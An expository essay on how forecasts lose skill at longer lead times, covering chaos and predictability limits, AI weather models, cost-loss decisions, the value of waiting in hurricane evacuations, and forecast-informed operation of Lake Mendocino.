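# How to act when predictions lose skill at longer horizons

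## What it means for a prediction to lose skill

Forecasts of changing systems, such as the weather, a river or an economy, tend to get worse the further ahead they reach. At some point a forecast becomes no better than the long-run average, but people often have to make decisions that depend on what happens after that point. Farmers sow before anyone can tell when the rains will come, and engineers set the height of a flood wall decades before the storms it will face. Decision theory deals with how to act well in these situations, but much of what is known about when forecasts lose skill comes from meteorology, where forecasters issue predictions every day and check them against what happened.

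### Skill and the base rate

The lead time of a forecast is the time between making it and the event it is about: a forecast issued on Monday for Thursday has a lead time of three days. The base rate is the long-run frequency or average of something. If it rains on 30% of April days in some town, then 30% is the base rate of April rain there. Meteorologists also call this climatology. Anyone with old records can issue it as a forecast, years ahead and at almost no cost, so it makes a natural yardstick. Skill is how much better a forecast does than a simple reference of this sort, and the usual way to score it is

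skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the reference).

A perfect forecast scores 1, one that only matches the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Climatology is the usual reference, but the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body whose global model other forecasters treat as a benchmark, also uses persistence, the assumption that the weather will stay as it is now. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025), a yearly review of the centre's performance, plots the error of ECMWF's six-day forecasts beside the error of persistence, which itself varies from year to year.

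A detailed forecast that has run past its range can do worse than the average. Suppose a forecast still shows realistic storms and heatwaves but has lost all connection with what will happen. Its departures from the average are then independent of the real departures, and each has variance σ², so the mean squared error is σ² + σ² = 2σ². Forecasting the average every day gives half that error, σ².

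If the predicted and real departures still have a correlation r, the error is 2σ²(1 − r) and the skill is 2r − 1, which reaches zero at r = 0.5. Meteorologists call r the anomaly correlation, and by convention they stop counting a forecast of large weather systems as useful when it drops below 0.6. A forecaster can improve a weak forecast by multiplying the predicted departures by r, which moves the forecast closer to the average as the correlation weakens. This reduces the error to σ²(1 − r²), which is never worse than the error from always predicting the average.

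Ensemble forecasts do much of this shrinking automatically. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, typically about 50, that start from slightly different states (Palmer 2024, *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*). If 20 of the 50 runs predict rain in a town on Friday, the forecaster can give a 40% chance of rain. The spread of the runs also shows how far to trust them, since the atmosphere is more predictable on some days than on others. Once the runs cover the whole range of weather usual for the season, a well-built ensemble gives only the base rate and has no skill left. The prediction horizon is the lead time at which this happens for a given forecaster and quantity.

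### Chaos and the horizon formula

Forecasts can fail because of a bad model or missing measurements, and better science can fix those problems. Chaos is harder to overcome. A chaotic system is deterministic, so the same starting state always leads to the same future, but tiny differences in the starting state grow roughly exponentially. Nobody measures the starting state exactly, so the forecast diverges from the real system.

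Let λ be the error growth rate. A small initial error then grows as

error(t) = initial error × exp(λt),

and it reaches the largest error the forecaster can tolerate after a time

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerable error ÷ initial error).

Mathematicians call the long-run average of λ the largest Lyapunov exponent. Its everyday counterpart is the doubling time, ln(2)/λ. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, whose work made chaos famous, put the doubling time for errors in the broad pattern of the weather at about three days; the figure comes from Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, the talk whose subtitle asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster starts with an error of 0.5 °C and can tolerate 4 °C. The formula gives these horizons for a doubling time of three days and for a faster one of a single day:

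| Initial error | Horizon, errors doubling every 3 days | Horizon, errors doubling every day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 9.0 days | 3.0 days |
| 0.05 °C | 19.0 days | 6.3 days |
| 0.005 °C | 28.9 days | 9.6 days |
| 0.0005 °C | 38.9 days | 13.0 days |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement precision adds ln(10)/λ to T, which is ten days in the middle column and 3.3 in the last. Measurements a million times more precise would add only sixty days, even at the slower growth rate. The growth rate matters far more than the precision, because T is inversely proportional to λ but grows only with the logarithm of precision.

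Under the formula, enough precision could make the horizon as long as anyone liked. Lorenz doubted this held for the atmosphere, because weather has structure at many sizes and errors in small features grow much faster than errors in large ones. In the 1972 talk, he said errors in the positions of individual clouds double within hours or less. After a day or so they disturb the larger pattern, and then grow like any other large-scale error. Halving the error in the broad pattern would extend the forecast by three days if nothing else interfered, but halving the error in the fine detail, which is very hard to do, would extend it by hours at most.

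Lorenz published the technical argument behind the talk in a 1969 paper, and Palmer gives a version of it in round numbers. Suppose a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts well for seven days. Halving the boxes' size lets the model follow smaller features, but errors in those features double twice as fast, so the gain is only 3.5 days. Halving the size again adds 1.75 days. The total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), which approaches 14 days and never passes it. The simple formula has no such limit, because each halving of the error adds the same amount of time. A system like this is formally deterministic, but no finite improvement in measurement can extend its forecasts past a fixed horizon.

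### Where the two-week limit stands

Whether the real atmosphere behaves like that is an empirical question that meteorologists still argue about. The familiar two-week figure is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper. According to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), Jule Charney and colleagues reported in 1966 that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolating from that result gave a limit of about two weeks.

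In 2019, Zhang, Sun and colleagues made a much more careful estimate in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* They ran ECMWF's operational model, which had a grid of about 9 km, from three dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016. From each date they ran ten forecasts whose starting states differed by as much as real measurement error would cause, and ten more whose differences were a tenth of that size. The first set lost useful skill (an anomaly correlation of 0.6) after about 10 days, and the second after 13 to 15 days. The smaller errors took three or four days to grow to the starting size of the larger ones, which is roughly one doubling a day, as in the last column of the table.

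So far this could be ordinary exponential growth. The evidence for a ceiling is that the small errors grew faster at first than the large ones did. Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth with

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε),

where ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum, a is the growth rate in large storm systems, and b is the error that keeps coming up from small processes such as thunderstorms. The b term does not depend on ε, so error appears even from a perfect start. Solving the equation for a start at zero gives the time to reach any level ε:

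T = 1/(a + b) × ln[(aε + b) ÷ (b(1 − ε))].

That number is finite as long as b is greater than zero. When Zhang and colleagues put a starting error of one ten-billionth into the fitted curve, the curve barely changed, and they concluded that improvements beyond the first tenfold would extend the forecast by only hours or even minutes. A single pair of runs with an American model on a 3 km grid, fine enough to represent thunderstorms directly, showed much the same error growth.

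This experiment measures how fast runs of the same model diverge from each other. The result applies to the atmosphere only if errors in the model spread from thunderstorms to storm systems at about the right rate, and the experiment used only six start dates. Researchers have also long disagreed about which errors matter in practice. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied error growth in simulations of two winter storms and found that most of the starting error lay in the largest features. They suggested that regional forecasts may often fail for that reason, and not because of errors spreading up from the smallest scales. Lorenz said something similar about the forecasts of 1972. Small-scale errors may still set the final limit on how far ahead we can predict, even if they aren't what spoils today's forecasts.

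AI weather models, which are neural networks trained on decades of reconstructed past weather, have reopened the question. On many common measures they now beat the best physics-based models at lead times up to about ten days. Because a network is differentiable, one can also work backwards from a forecast's error to find which change to the starting state would have made the forecast better. Vonich and Hakim did this with GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind. For each of 732 start times, two for every day of 2020, they compared the forecast with the actual weather, worked out how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted the numbers slightly and repeated the process.

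At ten days, the adjusted starting states cut the error by 86% on average and by 77% in the worst case. A smaller set of 61 forecasts was tuned over 32 days. In these, the anomaly correlation for the height of a mid-level pressure surface, a standard measure of the broad flow, stayed at 0.6 or more for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement error. On average they strengthened the tropical overturning circulation, which other evidence suggests is too weak in the standard reconstruction. Vonich and Hakim take this as a sign that the atmosphere is predictable at large scales for much longer than two weeks, and that small-scale errors may be only weakly linked to large ones.

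But Vonich and Hakim tuned the starting state on the same weather it was then used to predict, so information about the future could enter through the tuning, and some of it may have gone into correcting GraphCast's own faults. The same starting states cut the error at four days by 21% in a different AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, against 62% in GraphCast. To tune beyond 14 days, Vonich and Hakim had to switch to 64-bit numbers, because longer forecasts need ever finer adjustments to the starting state. This fits the horizon formula, by which a month of skill requires a starting state specified far more finely than any instrument can measure it. They say that nobody yet knows how to find such states in real time, so for now the result changes what may be possible in principle but not what a forecaster can do.

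Another reason for caution is that AI weather models leave out the mechanism in dispute. When a physics-based model is run from two nearly identical states, the difference between the runs grows very fast at first, and the smaller the initial difference, the faster it grows. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four recent AI models built to produce ensembles and found that they struggled to reproduce this rapid early growth, although errors in all four did move from small features to large ones over time. They used a single start date in June 2021, but earlier tests of other AI models gave the same result.

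In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (August 2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues trace the gap to the training data. Data on a grid tens of kilometres wide, sampled every 6 or 24 hours, contain few of the small, quick motions that drive the fast growth, so a network trained on them learns only the average effect of those motions on the large-scale flow. To test this, the researchers took a toy system with 8 slow variables tied to 256 fast ones and trained a dozen networks of identical design on records of it that varied in completeness. The networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. The network trained on all the variables at short intervals reproduced the fast growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

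They found the same tradeoff in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separately trained networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Run on its own, the 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour network's forecasts were useful for 2.0 days, and its small errors grew in a way that looked much more like the butterfly effect. Some of the drop is probably because the 1-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day and adds a little error each time. But in the toy system, networks that never saw the fast variables mostly kept their slow error growth even at the shortest step, so repetition does not seem to be the full explanation.

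Vonich and Hakim think the missing butterfly effect may not be a defect, because GraphCast's adjusted forecasts followed the real weather of 2020, and a model that lacked an essential piece of physics should have drifted away from it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think its absence helps large-scale forecasts but misleads anyone who wants to know how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. I would give more weight to the second view, because the forecasts were adjusted using later weather, which isn't available when an ordinary forecast is made. For anyone acting on a forecast today, the working figures are still those of Zhang and colleagues, who estimate that daily weather in the middle latitudes can be predicted about ten days ahead, with perhaps five more days possible.

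### Whose horizon, and for what

How far ahead weather can be forecast depends partly on the size of the feature. In the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, errors swamped features smaller than 200 km in under three days, those smaller than 400 km in under five, and those smaller than 1,000 km in under ten. A forecaster may be unable to predict tomorrow's thunderstorm but still have a good idea of next week's pressure pattern. The limit also depends on the forecasting system. ECMWF's useful range rose from about 7 days to 10 in the thirty years before Zhang and colleagues wrote. Two networks from the Pangu-Weather family had limits of 9.3 and 2.0 days when forecasting the same quantity.

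Averages can often be predicted further ahead than details. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon four weeks from now, but a forecaster may be able to say that the week as a whole will be wetter than usual. Lorenz raised this possibility in the 1972 talk, and *Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) gives a reason for it, which is that some parts of the climate system change slowly, above all the temperature of the sea surface. If warm water in some region tends to go with wet winters on a nearby coast, a forecaster who knows the state of the sea can quote the average of the wet winters instead of the average of all winters. Such a forecast has some skill as long as the sea is predictable, even though it contains no information about any one day. Seasonal monsoon forecasts use links of this kind.

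Lorenz thought the limit of predictability need not be the same for all averages. Yearly averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. He also gave the example of a forecast that the next ice age will not begin within a century, which is almost certain to be right.

Averaging forecasts can bring a real but very small gain. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that ECMWF ran in the autumn of 2025. Entrants forecast weekly averages three and four weeks ahead, giving a probability for each fifth of the historical range. Scores were set so that climatology gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1. For rainfall, the models of all six forecasting centres compared scored below climatology, even after routine correction for bias. Pooling the six brought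 the score above zero. The winning entry, from Guan's own team, scored 0.06 to 0.07. It largely learned the past mistakes of existing models and blended their forecasts with recent observations and climatology, a more elaborate form of the shrinking described above.

### Deciding when the skill is gone

Losing skill does not leave a decision-maker with nothing to go on, because the base rate is itself a probability. Take a fruit grower who can pay 10 to cover the crop on a given night, and who will lose 100 if frost strikes while it is uncovered. Covering costs 10 whatever happens. Leaving the crop open costs 100 times the probability of frost, on average. The grower should therefore cover when

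probability of frost > cost ÷ loss = 10 ÷ 100 = 10%.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule. It works as well with a base rate as with a forecast. Where frost comes on 4% of nights, a grower with no other information should never cover, and loses 4 a night on average. Where it comes on 15% of nights, the grower should always cover, and pays 10 a night instead of losing an expected 15. Aid agencies now use a rule of the same form. According to Palmer, they work out in advance, from costs and benefits, how probable an extreme event must be before they send supplies, then send them when the probability in the ensemble forecast passes that threshold.

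The rule also shows what skill is worth. Suppose a forecaster in the 4% town can identify the one night in ten when the chance of frost is 31%, and the chance on other nights is 1%. Averaged over all nights, the grower spends 1 on covering on the risky nights and loses 0.9 to frost on the others. The total is 1.9, compared with 4 without the forecast. A perfect forecast would reduce it to 0.4.

At a longer lead time, the forecaster's two probabilities might drift towards the base rate, to 9% and about 3.4%. The forecast still has skill, because it separates riskier nights from safer ones. But both probabilities are under 10%, so the grower never covers and the forecast doesn't help them. A neighbour who can cover for 5 should still act on the 9%. A forecast can therefore stop being useful to one person well before it loses skill, while someone with cheaper protection still benefits from it.

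If a weak forecast can be useless, can it be harmful? For an agent who uses it properly, no. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who maximises expected utility. Let U(a) be the utility of action a. Without the information, the agent gets the largest expected U(a) that any single action offers. With it, the agent can choose the best action separately for each message that might arrive, and

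E[ max over a of E(U(a) | message) ] ≥ max over a of E[U(a)].

The agent could ignore the message and always take the same action, which would give exactly the right-hand side, so choosing an action after seeing the message does at least as well. If the message has no connection with the event, the probabilities stay at the base rate and the choice doesn't change. The proof assumes that the information costs nothing, that the agent knows how reliable it is, and that nobody else behaves differently because the agent has it. The last assumption can easily fail in a negotiation or a war.

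The harm comes from trusting a forecast more than its record warrants. In the town where frost comes on 15% of nights, a forecaster could announce frost on 15% of nights chosen at random. The forecasts would have the right frequency but no skill. A grower who treated them as certain would cover the crop on the announced nights, at an average cost of 1.5 a night. On the other 85% of nights the crop would be open with a 15% chance of frost, for an average loss of 12.75. The total is 14.25 a night, compared with 10 for a grower who ignores the forecaster and always covers. In the 4% town, the same mistake raises the average cost only from 4 to 4.24, because frost there is too rare to justify covering every night.

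All of this assumes that the base rate is known. Economists speak of risk when the probabilities are known, as they roughly are for frost in a town with a century of records. Under deep uncertainty, people do not know the probabilities or cannot agree on them. Risk can turn into deep uncertainty, because past frequencies are a good guide only if the process that produced them has not changed. Lorenz observed that the statistics of the atmosphere can differ a good deal from one long period to the next, so that land people once farmed for centuries may now be desert. When the process may change, using the base rate is itself a forecast that past frequencies will continue, and it too can lose skill at longer horizons.

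Three ideas help when the probabilities are poor or will soon improve. Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known, as when a builder leaves room to raise a wall later. A robust choice does acceptably across many possible futures, though it may be best in none. People often look for one by keeping the largest regret small, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight. Receding-horizon control means planning some steps ahead, carrying out only the first, observing the result and planning again, so that no action relies on a forecast older than one step.

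## Hurricane evacuations and the value of waiting

Officials usually have to decide whether to order a hurricane evacuation two or three days ahead, before anyone can say where the storm will land. After a firm order, households alone need about a day to pack, gather their relatives and leave. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a new forecast every six hours, and the forecasts improve as the storm gets closer. The NHC draws a circle around each predicted position that should contain the storm's centre two times out of three. According to *Roads or Radar* (Kim and Bickel, 2008), the radius of that circle in 2007 was 326 nautical miles five days ahead, 179 three days ahead and 69 one day ahead.

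Evacuations are expensive, and officials cannot recover the money if the storm turns away. Taylor (2007), in a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, put the cost of fully evacuating the Marine Corps bases in eastern North Carolina at $30–50 million. Evacuations can also be deadly. Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency managers, cites the deaths of people leaving Houston before Hurricane Rita in 2005.

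An official who does nothing at six in the morning can still act at noon, with a newer forecast, but the cost-loss rule treats the decision as a single choice between acting and never acting. The decision analyst Eva Regnier and the meteorologist Patrick Harr modeled the option to wait, first in a short conference paper, *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, and then in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (2006). In their model, an official chooses every six hours between protecting and waiting, knowing that better forecasts are coming.

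### When a day's delay pays

Suppose that preparing a town today costs 10 and averts a loss of 100 if the hurricane strikes, and that the chance of a strike is 15%. Not preparing would cost 15 on average, so the cost-loss rule favours preparing now. But tomorrow's forecast will put the chance at either 60% (one chance in five) or 3.75% (four chances in five). Weighted by their probabilities, these average to today's 15%, as they must if today's forecast is sound.

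If the forecast says 60%, the official prepares late, which costs 14 because the work is rushed. If it says 3.75%, the official does nothing and accepts an average loss of 3.75. The expected cost of waiting is

0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 3.75 = 5.8,

compared with 10 for preparing now. The difference of 4.2 is the option value of waiting. All of it comes from the new forecast. If tomorrow's forecast were certain to say 15% again, the official would end up preparing for 14, and the delay would have wasted 4.

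Waiting reduces the share of preparations that turn out to be false alarms from 85% to 40%, but one strike in five then hits an unprepared town.

Now suppose the forecasts are the same, but late preparation fails half the time, perhaps because the roads jam and the town can't clear its streets in a day. When the forecast says 60%, preparing late costs 14 plus an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30, for a total of 44, which is still less than the expected loss of 60 from doing nothing. But the expected cost of waiting rises to 0.2 × 44 + 3 = 11.8, so the official should act now. Waiting has the lower expected cost only if late preparation fails less than 35% of the time.

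Two economics papers of 1974 independently established the general principle: Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Both dealt with projects that cannot be undone, such as building on wild land. A planner who leaves the land alone this year can still build next year. So even if the average benefit of building exceeds the average cost, a planner who expects to learn more should build now only if that does better on average than waiting and then choosing. Henry showed that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will make the irreversible choice too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk. In the hurricane example, preparing now saves 5 on average compared with never preparing, but waiting saves 9.2.

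Unlike leaving the wild land alone, doing nothing about a hurricane eventually becomes irreversible. The land will still be there next year, but the hours available for clearing a coast run out. Waiting for a better forecast has no value if the forecast arrives too late to evacuate.

Kim and Bickel show this happening in an earlier version of their paper. In their example, an official receives up to 30 forecasts, one every six hours. Evacuating costs 1, a strike on a full town costs 5, and the share of the loss that an evacuation can prevent falls steadily to zero as the storm approaches. If no more forecasts were coming, the official could use the cost-loss rule, counting only the loss that evacuating can still prevent. Under this rule, evacuating after the first forecast is worthwhile if the chance of a strike is above 21%. With seven forecasts left the threshold is 86%, and soon afterwards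 it passes 100%, so evacuating is no longer worthwhile even if the storm is certain to strike.

Planners can sometimes keep an option available for longer. *D Minus Months* (Regnier and Feldmeier, 2022) describes how the planners of the 1944 Normandy landings kept the launch decision open until the last possible hour, so that General Eisenhower and his staff could use the critical forecasts.

### How much waiting is worth with real storms

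To find out how much waiting would save, Regnier and Harr used the recorded tracks of 538 Atlantic storms from 1950 to 2002 to model how forecasts change as a storm approaches. *The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability* (Lederer, 2008) gives the details. The model divides the ocean into cells of one degree of latitude by one of longitude, and a storm's state is the cell that contains its centre. In and around the Caribbean, where a turn can decide which coast the storm hits, the state also includes whether the storm is heading north, west or some other way. The records contain 3,333 such states, and the model adds one for storms that have ended.

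The chance of moving from state j to state k in six hours, written q(j,k), is the share of past storms in j that did so. This is a Markov model, meaning that the next step depends only on the present state. The chance that a storm in state j eventually strikes a given town is the average of the chances in the states it may move to next, weighted by q(j,k).

Regnier and Harr then gave each state a value V, the expected cost to an official who acts as well as possible from there on. The loss from a strike on an unprepared town is set at 1. If the storm reaches the town and nobody has prepared, V is 1. If the official prepares, V is the cost of preparing, which depends on the time left. If the official waits, V is the average over the next states, Σ q(j,k) V(k). The official should prepare when

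cost of preparing now ≤ Σ q(j,k) V(k).

Regnier and Harr compared this with an official who also looks at the forecast every six hours, but who applies the cost-loss rule each time without considering future forecasts. In both cases, preparing costs 0.1 until the critical lead time, which is how long a full preparation takes, and then the cost climbs towards 1.

Taking future forecasts into account reduced expected costs by up to 6% for Norfolk, Virginia, and up to 8% for Galveston, Texas. In 10,000 simulated storms, it cut false alarms by about a quarter but slightly increased late preparations and strikes on unprepared towns. The savings came from waiting another 6 to 12 hours, and were largest when preparation took 24 to 60 hours. The next forecast probably adds too little at much longer lead times, and the current forecast is already good at much shorter ones.

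These savings are far below the 42% in the example above, where one day's forecast resolves most of the uncertainty. In the model, both officials also wait at no cost until the critical lead time, so only the waiting after that point can make a difference. The storm model is cruder than a real forecast because it leaves out the surrounding weather. Each official would have to redo the calculation with their own costs.

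If waiting helps only this much, most of the difficulty must come from the forecasts available when an official has to decide. In *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, Regnier (2008) calculated that, with typical evacuation times and track uncertainty, officials who want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that strikes must accept that at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms. For some places the figure is over 90%.

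The reason is that a town is small compared with the area where the storm might go. In Kim and Bickel's example, the likely error in the landfall point is ten times the town's radius when four periods remain and 2.5 times the radius when one remains. Even if the town lies exactly on the forecast track, its chance of a strike is only 8% with four periods left and 31% with one left. Anyone who has to act four periods ahead and wants to miss few strikes must order people out at probabilities like 8%, and most of those evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary.

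This makes it valuable to need less lead time. Regnier estimated that reducing lead time from 72 to 48 hours for major population centres could save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs. In *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, Regnier (2020) used the NHC's forecasts from 2014 to 2018 and found that, for decision-makers in some regions who need 48 to 72 hours, each six-hour reduction can cut the false alarm rate by more than 10%.

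In practice, officials vary a lot in how long they wait. *Community Response to Hurricane Threat* used post-storm surveys and found that nearly 30% of local governments issued evacuation warnings before the NHC had issued a hurricane warning, while 5% waited more than 25 hours after it. In an experiment reported in *Informational Determinants of Large-area Hurricane Evacuations*, Dormady (2022) gave emergency managers the forecasts for Hurricane Rita. Managers who were better with numbers were almost twice as likely to give coastal communities extra time, which averaged 8.8 hours. Participants also knowingly ordered more people to evacuate than necessary, but good numeracy reduced that excess by more than half.

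### Faster roads or better forecasts

Officials can improve these decisions by investing in better forecasts, or by evacuating the coast faster so that they can wait for later forecasts. If everyone could leave instantly when a hurricane arrived, nobody would need to predict it. In Kim and Bickel's earlier paper, doubling the evacuation speed let the official wait until the 22nd forecast instead of the 18th.

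Their 2008 version compares the two investments for a storm with a 15% chance of striking as a hurricane in the upper half of Category 1, the weakest of the five categories. The table gives the fall in the official's expected cost, including evacuation and damage.

| What improves | Improved by 10% | Improved by 50% | Made perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the storm's track | 0.9% | 7.4% | 70.4% |
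| Forecast of its strength | 0.5% | 4.5% | not calculated |
| Speed of evacuation | 3.6% | 20.1% | 47.4% |

Modest improvements in evacuation speed are worth more than modest improvements in track forecasts, but a perfect track forecast is worth more than instant evacuation. Slightly sharper forecasts add little value because they rarely change what the official does. Kim and Bickel cite Katz and Murphy (1990), who found the same pattern, in which forecasts below some level of quality are worth nothing and value then rises at an increasing rate. By contrast, the first gains in evacuation speed help most.

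But cutting evacuation time by 10% and cutting forecast error by 10% may cost very different amounts, and Kim and Bickel decline to say which is the better investment. In a later dissertation, *Tradeoff between Investments in Infrastructure and Forecasting when Facing Natural Disaster Risk*, Kim found that the best mix of the two investments depends on the budget and on how much improvement is feasible.

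*The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) estimates what forecasts have been worth in practice, using the 31 hurricanes that made landfall in the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. It compares counties that had similar winds and rain but different forecast errors. Where the forecast wind speed was 8 to 10 metres per second too low, damage per county was more than $220 million higher than where the forecast was about right. Counties with a forecast of hurricane-force winds received about $36 million more in federal money for emergency protection, so forecasts seem to change what people do.

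Molina and Rudik estimate from these patterns that forecast improvements since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm. The federal programme created in 2007 to improve hurricane forecasts spent about $250 million between 2009 and 2019. The estimate assumes that people choose the level of protection that minimises their expected costs. In the underlying model, they choose once, after a single forecast, so the estimate leaves out whatever they gain by waiting for the next one.

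A forecast's value also depends heavily on who uses it. FIU's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (2026) reports a study of military bases that counted injuries, evacuations and lost public trust as well as damage. A skilled forecast saved about $200,000 per storm at small bases and more than $70 million at large ones.

### What AI forecasts have changed

AI weather models have recently made hurricane track forecasts much better. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using a Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts in 2025. According to the NHC, its own track forecasts that year were more accurate than their five-year average at every lead time. DeepMind's were slightly better still at short range. For Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica that October, slides from NOAA, the NHC's parent agency, show an official track error of only 11 nautical miles four days before landfall.

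By early September 2026, DeepMind's model was predicting storm tracks better than the NHC's official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific (Lowry 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*). When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle (Meszaros 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Not all other AI models did as well, and Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) sorts the models into distinct groups.

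AFP reported in November 2026 that the DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. For an official, that is roughly like cutting a day, or four of the six-hour steps that Regnier valued, off the time needed to clear the coast. Officials can then order evacuations later with fewer false alarms, or just as early with more confidence. The NHC faced the same choice when track errors fell during the 1990s and 2000s, and debated for years how to use the improvement, according to Weather Underground. It chose longer notice, and in 2010 began issuing hurricane warnings 36 hours ahead instead of 24.

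Forecasts of hurricanes' strength have improved less than forecasts of their paths. The NHC's intensity forecast errors in 2025 were larger than their five-year average, mainly because many storms strengthened very quickly. Kim and Bickel found, across 30 storms, that forecasts of strength at landfall shifted by about the same amount at every lead time, whereas forecasts of whether a place will be hit quickly become more certain as landfall nears. An official who waits will therefore learn a lot about where the storm is going, but the forecast of its strength may still change late.

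### Whether false alarms wear out trust

If three evacuations in four are unnecessary, people may stop obeying the orders, which would be another reason to wait that the example above leaves out. In 1996, South Carolina officials ordered evacuations for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran within two months, and both storms hit North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998), the best-known test of this for hurricanes, surveyed coastal residents afterwards and found that the first false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time. The study covers one pair of storms and relies partly on people's own accounts of their reasons.

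The effect of false alarms shows up in tornado data, which cover many more cases. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States where different shares of tornado warnings had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people, after adjusting for the storm's strength and other differences. Tornado warnings are far more common than hurricane evacuations, so residents have more chances to learn that the warnings are often wrong. A single unnecessary hurricane evacuation probably reduces trust only slightly, but a place that orders one every year or two may see a loss of trust closer to that caused by false tornado warnings.

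How officials word a warning may matter as much as how often it is wrong. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the rate of false alarms did not significantly change how often the volunteers followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing made them follow it more often and make better decisions.

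## Lake Mendocino, a reservoir run on a five-day forecast

Since 2018, the operators of Coyote Valley Dam in northern California have used forecasts of the next few days to decide how much water to keep in Lake Mendocino through the winter. They can release a lot of water in less time than the forecasts cover, which makes their problem easier than that of officials facing a hurricane, who often have to act two or three days ahead, when the storm's track is still uncertain.

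Lake Mendocino is a reservoir on a branch of the Russian River. The US Army Corps of Engineers owns the dam and controls releases when the lake rises into the space reserved for floods. Below that level, the regional water agency, Sonoma Water, controls them. Keeping the lake nearly empty leaves the most room to catch a flood, but towns, farms and salmon need the water a full lake would store for the dry summer.

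### A limit set by past weather

The lake holds 116,500 acre-feet before water runs over the spillway. An acre-foot is 43,560 cubic feet, enough to cover an acre to a depth of one foot. The Corps's manual from the 1950s set a seasonal limit, known as the guide curve, of 68,400 acre-feet in winter and 111,000 in summer. Operators lowered the lake during October and let it refill between 1 March and 10 May. If a winter storm pushed the lake over the limit, they released the excess as fast as they could, even if no more rain was on the way.

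This policy uses only the base rate. Winters there are wet on average, so the engineers kept 48,100 acre-feet empty every winter, including the dry ones. *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) describes how this could waste water. Storms in December 2012 brought plenty of water, but the rule did not let operators save it. Little rain followed, and the lake fell steeply over the next two years.

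The base rate had also changed, because less water was reaching the lake through a tunnel from the Eel River. In 2004 federal regulators amended the licence of the hydroelectric project that runs the tunnel, and the flow fell once the project began following the new terms in 2006. According to the Lake Mendocino FIRO Steering Committee's *Water Year (WY) 2020 Deviation Request, Lake Mendocino* (2019), the transfers averaged about 150,000 acre-feet a year up to 2006 and about 65,000 from 2007 to 2017. Much of the loss came in spring, when the lake was supposed to refill.

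### Holding only what can be released in time

The committee of water agencies, U.S. Army Corps of Engineers staff and scientists began work in 2014 on forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO). Their method lets operators keep up to 11,650 acre-feet above the old winter limit, for a total of 80,050 acre-feet. The Corps' *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025), the notice for the draft rules, ties this extra storage to the National Weather Service's five-day streamflow forecast.

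Corps engineers modelled a simple rule for using such a forecast. If the forecast five-day inflow is below 15,000 acre-feet, the lake may stay 11,000 acre-feet above the old limit. If it is above 15,000, operators lower the lake to the old limit, and if it is above 20,000, they lower it to 10,000 below that limit. The lake may rise again only once the forecast has dropped 3,000 acre-feet below the threshold that triggered the lowering, so a forecast that hovers around 15,000 does not keep changing the target.

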